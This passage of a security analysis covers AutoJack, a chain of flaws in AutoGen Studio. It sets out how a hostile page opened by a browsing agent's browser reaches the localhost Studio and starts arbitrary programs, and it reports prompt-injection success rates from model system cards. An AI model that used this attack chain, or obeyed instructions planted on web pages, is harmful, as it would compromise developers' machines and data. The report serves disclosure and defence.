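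The missing login check, one of the three flaws that Microsoft says make up AutoJack, affected only developers who had turned on a login. Microsoft's comparison shows that with the login off, neither the MCP connection nor the rest of AutoGen Studio required authentication. On a default installation, the attack therefore depended on the other two flaws, in the Origin check and the launcher.

All three flaws mattered on an installation with a login. A developer worried about strangers reaching the Studio might well have turned on the login, which would have been a sensible precaution against this attack if the MCP handler had checked for the token. Because of the flaw in the login check, the developer did not have that protection and had no sign that it was missing.

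### The March 2026 repair

Microsoft lists two changes in the repair. One is that the launcher no longer takes its settings from the request that opens the WebSocket. A separate request now delivers the settings first, and the Studio stores them on the server under a unique identifier. The WebSocket connection then supplies only the identifier. The Studio finds the matching settings, removes them from storage so that nobody can reuse the identifier, and starts the program. If it does not recognize the identifier, it closes the connection. According to Microsoft, a comment in the new code gives the purpose as stopping attackers from inserting their own settings when they open a connection.

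The other change addresses the flaw in the login check. The middleware no longer skips MCP requests, so they go through the same check as the Studio's ordinary functions. The middleware could not check WebSockets in the usual way, but the settings now arrive in an ordinary request, which it can check. The protection still works only if the developer turns on a login.

Microsoft mentions no change to the Origin check. It says the attack does not work on current builds, which is plausible even if the check is unchanged. The page in the demonstration relied on sending the launcher's settings as it opened the connection, and AutoGen Studio now ignores settings sent that way.

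Microsoft doesn't list an allowlist of programs among the repairs either, although it recommends one to other developers. Its two changes affect how a request reaches the launcher and who can send it. Developers can still try any MCP server they like, which is much of the purpose of a prototyping tool. In the MCP dispute described earlier, Anthropic held that products should control where settings come from, while OX Security proposed limiting which programs can start. Microsoft's repairs are closer to Anthropic's position.

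The warnings on the project's front page also became more detailed. In July 2025, the page said that the Studio was under active development and not ready for production. By late March 2026, it had gained a security section, which names protections the Studio lacks and encourages users to run their agents' code in Docker, which keeps programs in isolated containers. Dibia and colleagues had given a similar warning in their 2024 paper, so the Studio's limits were already public. But anyone who read only the front page when the MCP feature arrived would have seen a much shorter warning than the one there now.

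Dibia made another security change on 26 March, which requires some of the code that AutoGen loads to come from trusted sources. Microsoft does not connect this change with AutoJack.

The title of the 11 March commit included the words "harden MCP WebSocket endpoint", so anyone following the project could have learned, 14 weeks before Microsoft explained why, that this part of the Studio had needed strengthening.

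## The demonstration, the disclosure and who was exposed, June 2026

Microsoft published its account of AutoJack on 18 June 2026, 99 days after AutoGen Studio's maintainers repaired the code. Its researchers had first reported the flaws to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Security researchers usually wait for a repair before publishing, so that users can install it before attackers learn how the attack works. But the maintainers had repaired only the source code and had not published a package containing the repair, and some people could have installed the flawed code as a package.

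### The experiment

The researchers wrote two small programs for their test. One served a web page that contained little besides a hostile script. The other was an agent called the Web Content Summarizer, which had a simple form for entering a web address. The agent used MultimodalWebSurfer, a browsing component that comes with AutoGen, and its only instruction was to open the address and summarise the content.

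The researchers played both the developer and the attacker on a single workstation. They started AutoGen Studio, opened the summariser and gave it the address of the hostile page. The Windows calculator appeared on the desktop within seconds of the page loading in the agent's browser. Microsoft notes that AutoGen Studio, not the agent's browser, had launched it. Researchers often use the calculator in such demonstrations because it is harmless and easy to see.

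The summariser is reasonably representative of real agents because it used a standard component, and summarising pages is one of the most common jobs people give to browsing agents. It was a separate application from AutoGen Studio, which only had to be running on the same machine. A developer testing an agent in one window with AutoGen Studio open in another would have had the same setup.

### What a test on one workstation can show

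The test shows that the flaws work together. In Microsoft's setup, opening the page set off the full chain and launched the calculator. Someone reading the code might have suspected that a page could start a program, but might also have missed an obstacle along the way.

Microsoft does not say how many times the researchers ran the test, which model the agent used or whether they tried other browsers. These omissions matter less than they would for a prompt injection, which a model may follow one time and ignore the next. A script doesn't depend on the model's decision, so an attack that works once should usually work again on the same setup.

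The researchers entered the address of the hostile page themselves, so the test did not measure how often an attacker could lead an agent to one. Microsoft describes other routes, including a planted comment on a news site, but reports no results for them. It also does not estimate how many machines were vulnerable.

Running everything on one workstation may also have affected the result. The address used in the test is not known, because Microsoft gives the hostile page one ending in ".example", which internet standards reserve for illustrations. The program that served the page probably ran on the same workstation. If the agent's browser fetched the page from a localhost address, the Origin header would have contained localhost, and AutoGen Studio would have accepted the connection. That would explain why the Origin check failed, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with the WebSocket standard.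 It would also mean that the test did not show a page from a distant server getting past the check. This explanation is a guess. Repeating the test on the old code, with the page on a second computer, would show whether a remote page can get past the check.

### The dispute over PyPI

Microsoft's post says that the flawed code "never shipped in a published package" and that people who install AutoGen Studio from PyPI are not exposed to the attack. The post gives strong evidence of this for version 0.4.2.2, the current stable release. It says a check of the downloaded package found that the file for the MCP feature was missing, the main program did not refer to it, and a search of all 55 Python files found no trace of it.

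However, The Hacker News downloaded two newer pre-releases from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the flawed feature in both. Version 0.4.3.dev2 came out on 23 July 2025, and pepy.tech listed it in June 2026 as the latest version of the package. It had been public for 330 days when Microsoft wrote that no PyPI release had ever included the feature.

The two inspections don't contradict each other, since they covered different versions. Microsoft wrongly drew a conclusion about everything on PyPI from one version. It wrote "published package", which includes a pre-release that anyone can download from PyPI, so its conclusion was wrong even if "release" is taken to mean a stable release, as many developers would understand it.

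The post's inconsistency about the skipped login check, which it places in "the version on PyPI", also bears on this claim. The code it quotes there contains the address of the MCP feature, so it cannot have come from 0.4.2.2. The post doesn't make clear where the code did come from. The researchers may have copied it from a development build and labelled it wrongly, or they may have taken it from one of the pre-releases, which would be evidence against their own claim.

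The stable version lacked the MCP feature, so developers who wanted it had to install a pre-release or build the Studio from source. Microsoft's reassurance was wrong for pre-release users, many of whom had probably wanted the feature that contained the flaws. Those who read the post would have concluded that they didn't need to do anything.

Microsoft made the claim when it published the post in June, and the wording had not changed by August. As of December 2026, Microsoft appears not to have replied publicly to The Hacker News's finding. The Hacker News noted in June that neither pre-release had been "yanked", PyPI's term for withdrawing a build so that the installer ignores it unless a user names that exact version. There is no sign that the maintainers have withdrawn them since or published a repaired package.

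AutoJack also seems to have no CVE number. Many companies find vulnerable software by checking what they have installed against CVE lists, and that check would miss it. The two Semantic Kernel flaws that Microsoft described in May did have numbers. Microsoft may have decided AutoJack didn't need one if it considered the code unreleased, but the pre-releases undermine that reason.

| How the developer got AutoGen Studio | Flawed MCP feature present? | Source of the finding | Way to get a repaired copy |
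|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyPI installation, version 0.4.2.2 | No | Microsoft's inspection | None needed |
| PyPI pre-release 0.4.3.dev1 or 0.4.3.dev2 | Yes | The Hacker News's inspection | Build the current source code; PyPI has no repaired package |
| Source code from about July 2025 until the repair on 11 March 2026 | Yes | Microsoft's account and the project's history | Update the source code and rebuild |
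| Source code from the repair onwards | No, in its flawed form | Microsoft's description of the repair | None needed |

### How many people had the flawed code

Nobody has published a count of the people who had the flawed code, but download figures give a rough upper limit for the pre-releases. In June 2026, pepy.tech's table for the previous quarter listed eight versions of AutoGen Studio in order of downloads, from 0.4.2.2 with about 30,600, a third of the total, to the eighth with about 1,700. Neither pre-release was listed, so each presumably had no more than about 1,700 downloads that quarter. Together they made up at most 3,400 of roughly 91,000 downloads, or less than 4%. Their real share could be far smaller, because the table groups all the unlisted versions together.

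This limit applies to a single quarter. Interest in a pre-release is probably highest in the weeks after it comes out, which for 0.4.3.dev2 was the summer of 2025. The table is therefore weak evidence of how many people downloaded it over the full 330 days.

Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users. pepy.tech's figures include downloads by continuous integration systems, which automatically test software whenever someone changes it. These systems often reinstall every package for each test, so one project can produce hundreds of downloads without anyone opening the Studio. The second most downloaded version in the table was 0.1.5, with about 4,200 downloads. Few people would choose such an old version by hand in 2026, so much of that demand probably comes from automated systems set to install exactly that version. The figures can also undercount users, because a company may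 download a package once and then distribute it to its developers from an internal store.

PyPI's figures leave out people who built the Studio from source. Toulas (2026), in *Microsoft fixes AutoGen Studio flaw that enabled code execution*, calls AutoGen very popular and cites more than 59,000 stars and nearly 9,000 forks (copies of the code that other people keep on GitHub). Both numbers are for the whole AutoGen project, and the Studio is only one part of it. A star doesn't show that someone ran the software. A fork made while the flaws were in the main branch would have contained them until its owner added the fix, but there is no way to tell how many owners ran the Studio from their forks.

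Few people probably built it from source. On the Studio's package page, Dibia and colleagues recommend PyPI to anyone who does not plan to modify the code. Building from source also requires installing extra tools and building the web interface, which is a fair amount of work for a prototype.

A developer with the flawed code was at risk only if AutoGen Studio was running on the same machine as a browsing agent when the agent opened a hostile page. The number of people at risk was probably small, much smaller than the download figures suggest. Microsoft was likely right that exposure was limited, though it was wrong about where the limit lay.

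### Why there may never be a repaired package

On 1 October 2025, well before the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) announced a new framework to replace both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel as the focus of its work. The company said that many customers were using one of the two older projects in production, and that both would "remain supported" while most investment went to the new framework. Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, a notice to users from the maintainer Eric Zhu, promised security patches but no significant new features.

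Microsoft kept this promise in a narrow sense, since the maintainers fixed the flaws. But a fix in the source code reaches PyPI users only after someone builds and uploads a new package. Zhu's notice doesn't mention new packages.

By then, little work was going on in the project. AutoGen had 3,776 commits (saved changes to the code) in its first two years, according to Zhu's notice. Microsoft's project page listed 3,782 in April 2026, only six more after about half a year. At least two of those six were security changes: the AutoJack repair and, two weeks later, the restriction on loading code.

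The Studio's packages had fallen behind before maintenance mode began, so maintenance mode doesn't fully explain the missing package. According to Morph, a site that hosts a copy of the project's history, the maintainers raised AutoGen's version number to 0.7.4 in August 2025 and to 0.7.5 on 30 September. The Studio's latest PyPI upload was still the pre-release from July, so its users were already waiting for a new stable version when Microsoft shifted its attention elsewhere.

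A repaired package has probably become even less likely since then. The maintainers changed the maintenance notice on AutoGen's front page in April 2026, and by August Microsoft was describing the project there as "community managed going forward" and sending new users to Microsoft Agent Framework. One of the first people to reply to Zhu's notice had offered to help organise this kind of community management. Volunteers can propose code changes, but it is less clear who would now take responsibility for publishing a new version of the Studio.

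Microsoft's AutoJack post says the repair helped to protect users "ahead of full release and broader adoption", but a full release may never come. MCP support would be a significant new feature for anyone on the stable package, and Microsoft had said eight months earlier that AutoGen would not get any more of those. A developer with one of the pre-releases can go back to 0.4.2.2 and lose the MCP feature, or build the repaired version from source, as The Hacker News recommends.

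### Headlines and errors in the press

Fadilpašić's TechRadar article, *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed to deliver RCE payloads*, introduces its description of the attack with the words "in theory" and reports no real attacks, though its headline suggests they are happening.

The article gets the mechanism wrong, though. It says the agent would receive an instruction to download and run malicious code, whereas in Microsoft's test the page's script communicated directly with AutoGen Studio. A reader could easily mistake the attack for an ordinary prompt injection and assume that a model could have prevented it by refusing the instruction.

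Antipov (2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, used the headline *Попросил нейросеть почитать статью — остался без паролей* (roughly "Asked an AI to read an article and lost the passwords"). This went further than Microsoft's test, which only opened a calculator and took nobody's passwords. Still, someone who could run any program on a developer's computer might well steal passwords.

Some mistakes could have led readers to do the wrong thing. Daily Security Review's *Microsoft AutoGen AI Framework Vulnerable to Localhost RCE* says the researchers demonstrated the attack with PowerShell, a Windows tool that runs typed commands. Microsoft said the launcher would accept PowerShell, but its demonstration opened the calculator. The article also lists phishing emails among the ways to deliver the attack and says the developer would see only a briefly loaded page. This suggests that the developer's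 own browser would open the page, but the attack Microsoft described needs an agent's browser.

Daily Security Review advises developers to install the latest update immediately. This was not much help in June 2026, because developers with the stable package did not need an update and PyPI had no repaired build for those with a pre-release. The newest build on PyPI was one of the two that contained the flaws.

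Other outlets repeated Microsoft's claim about PyPI. Windows Report's *Microsoft Patches AutoGen Studio Bug Chain That Allowed Arbitrary Command Execution* says that people who installed the Studio from PyPI are not affected. Toulas says they "were never exposed", and that developers who built from GitHub were affected "for a short period". Microsoft had written only of a "window". If the feature arrived with the July 2025 update, that window lasted 238 days, based on the dates in Dibia and colleagues' code folder. A copy built during that time stayed vulnerable until its owner updated it.

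These reports accurately described what Microsoft had said. The Hacker News learned more by opening the packages, which required only some knowledge of Python.

### Whether anyone used the attack

The Hacker News stated that Microsoft reported no exploitation. Microsoft mentioned no attacks in its post, but it did not say that its researchers had looked for any and found none. It also gave companies searches to run on their own machines and told them to treat suspicious results as a possible break-in, so it evidently did not rule out that someone had used the flaws.

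No report of a real attack using AutoJack seems to have appeared by December 2026. This is weaker evidence that no attacks occurred than it would be for a better-known flaw. A victim might notice nothing, since the agent's browser runs out of sight and an attacker would choose a less conspicuous program than the calculator. The US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities lists flaws by CVE number, so AutoJack could not appear there without one.

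Still, attackers had little reason to use AutoJack. They would have had to find developers with an unusual build of a research prototype and reach them while the Studio and a browsing agent were both running. Criminals had easier ways into the computers of people using AI agents, such as the malicious plugins they spread through OpenClaw's marketplace in early 2026. Quite likely, nobody ever used AutoJack outside a laboratory, though the public evidence cannot confirm this.

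## Advice from Microsoft and other defences, June to December 2026

A developer can interrupt AutoJack when the agent opens the hostile page, when the page's script contacts AutoGen Studio, or when AutoGen Studio starts a program. Microsoft's researchers gave advice on each step because they expect the same pattern in other developer tools.

Microsoft's simplest advice is not to run AutoGen Studio on the same machine as a browsing agent that handles untrusted content. This would have stopped AutoJack completely, but it is awkward because AutoGen Studio is meant for trying out agents, and many useful agents browse. Most of the other measures are for people who want to run both on the same machine.

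### Keeping the agent away from hostile pages

Prompt Shields, Microsoft's filter for prompt injection, can help only before the agent opens the hostile page, because it does not intercept the page's script. Microsoft adds that the filter's warnings can alert a company's security staff to attempts they might otherwise miss.

The filter has nothing to detect when a user pastes the attacker's address into a form, which is how the researchers delivered the page in their test. The Hacker News notes that a planted link is also enough, and a link doesn't have to contain an instruction.

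Microsoft also suggests using Defender, its security software, to block malicious sites. This works only for sites that someone has already identified as malicious, and only if the agent's browser sends its traffic through the part of the operating system that Defender inspects. Blocking sites this way is probably most useful after an attack, when a company can block the attacker's site on all its machines at once.

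The researchers recommend PyRIT for agents still in development. This free Microsoft tool automates test attacks, including planted instructions. Developers can use it to see how easily a page could steer the agent, but not whether a page's script could reach a local service.

### The browser permission for local connections

Chrome, Edge and Firefox now ask the user before a public website can contact a local address. Browser makers were introducing this feature, called Local Network Access, at around the time of Microsoft's post, which doesn't mention it. WICG's draft standard, *Local Network Access*, says that the internet has distinguished private from public addresses for over two decades, but that browsers have made little progress in keeping them apart.

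Google (2025) announced the feature in June 2025 as an optional test in Chrome 138. Google mainly wanted to protect routers and other devices from forged requests and to make it harder for sites to identify visitors by what is on their network. The permission also covers programs running on the visitor's own computer.

MDN's *Local network access*, a guide for web developers, describes how it works. The browser sorts addresses into public, local network, and loopback. When a page from a public address tries to contact a loopback address, the browser shows a dialog and connects only if the user allows it. If the page arrived over an unencrypted connection, the browser blocks the request without asking. Microsoft's write-up gives the hostile page an unencrypted address, so a browser following these rules would block its request. A real attacker could easily avoid this block by encrypting the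 site, which is usually free.

This defence has an advantage over the Origin check because the browser enforces it without any action by the local service. It also doesn't depend on the unexplained step in Microsoft's account, because the browser checks where the page came from on the network rather than the Origin header.

The permission did not at first cover WebSockets, the connections that matter most for AutoJack. On 19 February 2026, Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) proposed extending it to them because local WebSockets were open to many of the same attacks. Chromium's developers planned the change for Chrome 147 on desktop and Android, and three reviewers had approved it by 18 March. The developers had already delayed it several times while they consulted people whose products connect to local programs. Their usage statistics put such connections at roughly 0.1%, so most people should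 rarely see the prompt. They suspected that some of these connections came from websites checking for fraud.

Mozilla followed in the summer, turning the protections on by default for desktop users in Firefox 153 and extending them to WebSockets in Firefox 154, CyberInsider reports. Firefox 154 came out on 18 August 2026, according to MDN's *Firefox 154 release notes for developers* (2026). Edge introduced the restrictions in version 143, and Microsoft's guidance for Edge listed WebSockets among the connections it planned to add "soon". Edge is built on Chromium, so it has probably received the February change since then.

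Microsoft's researchers reported the AutoGen Studio flaws before the 11 March fix, so they presumably ran their test in a browser that didn't yet restrict WebSockets. In a current browser, a page from the internet should need permission to make the same connection.

The permission still leaves gaps. People can click "Allow" without understanding the prompt. In a Radboud University thesis, *Local Network Access Standard*, van Ieperen (2026) found that the prompts work well against traditional DNS rebinding but offer less protection when an attacker controls both a website and an app on the same device. The restrictions also apply only to browsers, so they don't limit agents' tools for running code.

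The permission also does not cover pages served from localhost, and the hostile page in Microsoft's test may have been one. Someone who repeated the test on one workstation with the old AutoGen Studio code might therefore still see the calculator open, even in a browser that would have blocked the attack from a page hosted elsewhere.

### Whether agents' browsers enforce it

A permission dialog is designed for a person to answer. A headless browser has no window to show it in, and the person who gave the agent its task may be doing something else. The restriction therefore protects agents only if the browser applies it and treats the lack of an answer as a refusal.

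Many browsing agents, including the one in Microsoft's demonstration, use Playwright, a Microsoft tool that lets programs control a browser. Playwright installs its own copy of the browser, so updating Chrome on a laptop does not update the agent's browser. According to Playwright's *Release notes*, version 1.59 was the first to come with Chromium 147, the version planned to restrict WebSockets. Playwright 1.65 comes with Chromium 158. A developer who installed Playwright in 2025 and never updated it would still have a browser from before the change.

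A recent version doesn't guarantee protection either. The release notes don't cover whether Playwright's headless browser enforces the permission, and neither Google nor Playwright appears to have documented what happens to WebSockets in that case.

One user's report suggests that headless browsers enforce at least part of Chrome's Local Network Access permission. In *Handle Chrome's Local Network Access permission prompt*, sam-yh, a user of the testing tool TestCafe, complained that the prompt in Chrome 141 blocked tests until someone dealt with it, even in headless mode. But the permission didn't cover WebSockets then, and the complaint was about Chrome itself, whereas Playwright has used a separate build called chrome-headless-shell for headless browsing since version 1.57. An up-to-date agent browser would probably block AutoJack's connection, but a developer shouldn't rely on this without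 testing it.

Developers can also switch the protection off. Playwright has let programs grant the permission in advance since version 1.56.1, according to a changelog copied by pyup-bot, an automated update service. Autify's *How to bypass the local access permission dialog* shows users of its testing product how to do this with one line of code. Autify warns that another method in the guide relaxes the browser's security and belongs only in a test environment. The line of code doesn't name a site, and according to Playwright's *BrowserContext*, a grant is limited to one site only if the developer names it. Someone who adds the line so that an agent can test a website running on their laptop may therefore open localhost to every page the agent visits.

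Playwright also offers a more direct defence. A developer can have it inspect the requests and WebSockets that pages open and refuse those that lead to localhost. Playwright's documentation presents this feature as a way to test websites, and it has limits as a security measure. It covers only WebSockets opened after the developer sets it up, and it can miss ordinary requests that pass through a service worker, a script that a site leaves running in the background, so Playwright recommends blocking service workers. Even so, a rule against localhost connections would take little work to add to an agent that doesn't need to visit local pages.

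### A login on every local service

If a script does reach a local service, a login can still stop it. Microsoft advises developers to require authentication for any sensitive control plane on localhost, including debugging tools, MCP controls, test databases and programs that run code. This is probably the most broadly useful advice in the post, because it protects against scripts in a person's browser as well as an agent's and would have prevented most of the attacks on local services described earlier.

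For AutoGen Studio, Microsoft recommends a reverse proxy, a separate program that receives every request and passes it on only if the sender has logged in. The researchers advise against relying on the Studio's own login alone, which makes sense because it had not covered the MCP feature. Since the proxy checks every request, it would also protect features added later.

The proxy helps only if scripts can't bypass it. If the Studio still accepts connections at its usual localhost address, a script can connect to it directly. The developer has to run the Studio somewhere only the proxy can reach, such as a container, which is more work than Microsoft's one-line recommendation suggests.

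Microsoft also advises users to have the Studio listen only on localhost and to block traffic from other machines with a firewall. These are sensible protections against an attacker on the same network, which was a danger for users of MCP Inspector. They would not have stopped AutoJack, because its traffic never left the computer.

### What MCP requires of local servers

The MCP specification only partly supports the advice about logins. The November 2025 version requires a server reached through web requests to check the Origin header, a check that Microsoft considers insufficient when an agent is on the machine. The specification recommends, but does not require, that such a server authenticate every connection and, if it runs locally, listen only on localhost.

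A local server can avoid the problem by using standard input and output, a private channel between an application and a program it has started. A web page cannot connect to that channel. AutoGen Studio used this channel, but the attack still worked because the hostile page connected to the Studio, which then started the program. The specification's rules for servers did not cover the Studio's own connection to its users.

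The protocol's Security Best Practices are more relevant to the flaw. They say that an application that offers one-click installation of a local server must first show the user the exact command and get their approval. A similar step in AutoGen Studio would have shown the developer a request to start the Windows calculator, which most people would have found odd. The step might have worked less well with a less obviously suspicious command, particularly if the developer approved several a day.

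### An allowlist of programs

Microsoft recommends an allowlist of the programs that may start as MCP servers, in case a script reaches the Studio and gets past any login.

An allowlist works best when each permitted program does one narrow job, but npx, the tool in OX Security's example, is broader than that. A stricter list would specify the whole command, including which server to run. That suits a finished product with five known servers, but developers using a prototyping tool would have to edit the list every time they wanted to try a new server.

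### Separate accounts, containers and machines

Microsoft advises developers to keep the agent's browsing separate from their own identity by using a different user account, a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). It presents these as alternatives, but the three would have affected AutoJack very differently.

Running the agent under a separate user account would not have stopped the attack or reduced the damage. Accounts on the same computer normally share one localhost, so a script on the hostile page the agent opened could still have reached the Studio. The Studio would then have started the program with the permissions of whoever was running the Studio, not the agent's. A separate account does help in other cases, such as when a planted instruction tells an agent to read the developer's files.

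A container or virtual machine normally has its own localhost, so a script in the browser of an agent running inside one could not use localhost to reach AutoGen Studio on the developer's laptop. This would have stopped AutoJack unless the developer had configured the container to share the laptop's network or connect back to it.

Microsoft also recommends using a low-privilege account, and the Studio itself is the better program to run under it. The attack would still start a program, but that program could not open the developer's private files or change the system. Microsoft suggests a sandboxed profile or container for the same purpose. If the Studio and the agent share a container, the attack can still succeed inside it, and the attacker gets whatever the developer has put there, usually including the access key for a paid model.

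Windows Sandbox is a ready-made version of this idea. It comes with the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows and deletes its contents when the user closes it. Microsoft recommends it for one-off experiments. For longer projects, Microsoft offers Dev Box, a workstation in its cloud that a company's IT staff manage. An agent and AutoGen Studio on the same Dev Box would still share a localhost, so the main benefit is that the machine has fewer personal files and closer supervision.

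Microsoft's researchers write that Entra Agent ID, a service that gives each agent its own identity in a company's systems, limits the damage from attacks such as AutoJack because the agent no longer inherits the developer's privileges. This seems doubtful for the attack they demonstrated, because the harmful program ran under the developer's Windows account and did not use the agent's identity. Entra's other controls are more relevant because they make stolen credentials less useful. They can refuse access from a machine that looks compromised, or grant administrator rights only when someone needs them.

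### Watching for unexpected programs

If every other defence fails, a company can still notice the program. A tool like AutoGen Studio runs in Python and has little reason to start a Windows system utility, so Microsoft considers Defender well suited to catching the last step of the attack. The researchers also published three searches that Defender customers can run on their records:

- One finds cases in which AutoGen Studio started any of twelve programs, including command shells, download tools and Windows utilities that attackers often misuse.
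- Another finds connections to the Studio's MCP feature that carried launch settings, as the hostile page's request did.
- The broadest finds browser-automation programs that contacted sites outside a short list of Microsoft's own.

The calculator isn't among the twelve programs, so the search for unexpected programs would have missed Microsoft's own demonstration. Leaving it out is reasonable, since a real attacker would be more likely to use a command shell, but an attacker could also use another program that isn't on the list. The search would also raise a false alarm for a legitimate MCP server that starts through a shell.

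The search for connections works best with a sensor that records WebSocket requests inside the computer, and many companies don't have one. Microsoft partly acknowledges this problem. The search for outside sites would match almost any browsing agent working normally, so it is a poor alarm by itself. It could help an investigator who already has a suspicious event and wants to know which page the agent had just visited.

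All three searches cover the previous 30 days unless the user changes the range. Microsoft published them on 18 June, so a search run that day went back to 19 May, more than two months after the repair. With that range, it could find an attack on someone still running an old copy, but not one from the previous autumn.

If a suspicious result dates from a time when AutoGen Studio was running alongside an agent, the researchers advise replacing every password and token on the machine and checking which programs start automatically. They also warn that Defender's software inventory may not list Python packages, so a company could have AutoGen Studio installed without knowing it.

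Many of the products Microsoft recommends are its own, and it notes that protection depends on the customer's licences and how the products are set up. A company that already pays for Defender and Entra may as well use them. An independent developer can do without most of them, since the steps that would have stopped AutoJack outright (updating the code, requiring a login on the repaired version, or putting the agent in a container) don't require a security subscription.

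### One laptop, before and after

Suppose a developer uses an agent to summarise web pages and AutoGen Studio to try out MCP servers. She built the Studio from source in November 2025 and runs it on her laptop under her everyday account, with the login turned off. Her summariser runs in another window. The laptop holds her employer's source code and the access keys for two cloud services.

She pastes in a link from a newsletter, and the page turns out to be hostile. While the summariser reads it, the page's script connects to the Studio and starts a program that can open everything she can. She gets her summary as usual, and if the attacker chose a program with no window, she has no reason to think anything went wrong.

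After reading Microsoft's advice, she could make these changes:

| Change | Effect on the attack | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| Update the Studio's source code and rebuild it | The Studio ignores launch settings sent by the page | Rebuilding the web interface, and redoing any changes she had made to the code |
| Move the summariser into a container | The page's script finds no Studio at the container's localhost | Learning a container tool, and moving files in and out |
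| Run the Studio under a low-privilege account | A program started by the Studio cannot open her private files | Copying across any files she wants an MCP server to use |
| Turn on the Studio's login, once she has the repaired code | The Studio refuses requests without a token | Setting up a sign-in service and logging in for each session |

Updating takes her the least effort and fixes the known flaws, so it should come first. The container takes more work, but it also protects the other services on her laptop, including any with undiscovered flaws. After those two changes, the login adds less protection for someone working alone. The low-privilege account may bother her most in daily use, because she wants to test MCP servers on real files and has to copy those files over each time.

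She could also keep her old arrangement and close the Studio whenever she runs the summariser. That costs nothing, but it works only if she remembers every time. She also couldn't use the Studio to improve the summariser while it runs, which may be why she had both open.

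## Hijacking of browsing agents in tests and in real use, up to December 2026

By early 2026, people were planting instructions for AI agents on public websites, and in tests such instructions sometimes worked. There is much less public evidence that anyone has lost money or data because a website hijacked their agent. Headlines saying that agents "are being" hijacked were therefore partly right, since people were attempting it, but AutoJack was a poor example because it was a laboratory demonstration.

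Nearly all of this evidence concerns prompt injection, so it is of little use in assessing attacks like AutoJack, in which a page's script did the harm without having to manipulate the model.

### Anthropic's browser tests

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document reporting its tests of the model, Anthropic describes testing browsing agents in 129 environments that it had not used to train its models. Each environment contained an attack, a planted instruction written by professional testers. Anthropic chose environments where the agent would always encounter the attack, either in the page's text or in a screenshot. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the attack had succeeded.

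The agents ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can use a browser. Anthropic tested them without safeguards and then with auto mode, its strongest protection. In auto mode, an attack has to get past two filters, one that looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads and one that blocks dangerous-looking actions. The table gives the results for models that reason in writing before they act.

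| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments with at least one success, without safeguards | Successful attempts with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

The 0.08% for Opus 4.8 is one success in 1,290 attempts. Without auto mode, almost a third of attempts against the same model succeeded, so the safeguards around a model can affect how often attacks succeed more than the model itself does.

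Newer models are not always harder to hijack. VentureBeat's report on the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8 gives attack success rates, without safeguards, of 50.7% for the older Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 has the same 31.5% rate in both cards, so the test was probably the same. If so, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about five times as often as attacks on its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

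The Decoder called Opus 5's zero successful attacks "a big deal", noting that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The result is impressive, but 129 environments is a fairly small sample. By a common statistical rule of thumb, zero successes in 129 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, assuming the environments fairly represent what attackers would try.

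How strong the attacks were is also uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that the attacks in its browser test came from testing an older model, Opus 4.7, and that Anthropic then reused them on newer ones. The same was probably true of the July test. An attacker who worked directly on Opus 5 and auto mode might have found an attack that succeeded.

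The zero applies to Anthropic's own products because they include auto mode. A developer who connects a Claude model to a browser in a framework such as AutoGen would presumably have to add similar filters. Until they do, the column without safeguards is the better guide.

An earlier browser test gave the attacker 100 attempts in each environment and let it adapt to the model's responses. Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards of its browser extension and 1.4% with improved ones. This test used different attacks from the Opus 4.8 test, so the 8.0% is not evidence that Opus 4.5 was safer than Opus 4.8.

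### Comparisons between companies

Results from different companies are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has one section on prompt injection, which covers known attacks on connectors (links between the model and outside services). It reports a resistance score instead of the attackers' success rate. The card therefore has no figure that can be compared with Anthropic's browser results.

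The best common measure in these system cards is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. The security company Gray Swan built it with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from public competitions where people tried to make leading models do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several models. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and agents that control a computer through its screen, but has no separate category for browsing.

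The version in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Each figure below is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their filters for planted instructions, but tested the public versions of the other models, which may have had filters. If anything, this should have favoured the other companies, but Anthropic helped to create the benchmark and chose to publish the comparison.

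The figures also depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark contains. In July, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September it was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added newer attacks and begun to count cases in which a safety filter passed the request to an older model. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than any single percentage. In both versions the Claude models were much more resistant than the others, and in July an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5.

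Fable 5.1's remaining weakness was mostly in controlling a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. Screen control is the closest of the three to browsing, so the overall rate of 1.0% may understate the risk for a browsing agent.

### How small rates add up

An attack with a 0.1% success rate can still be a threat because the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%, this is about 1.5% after 15 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

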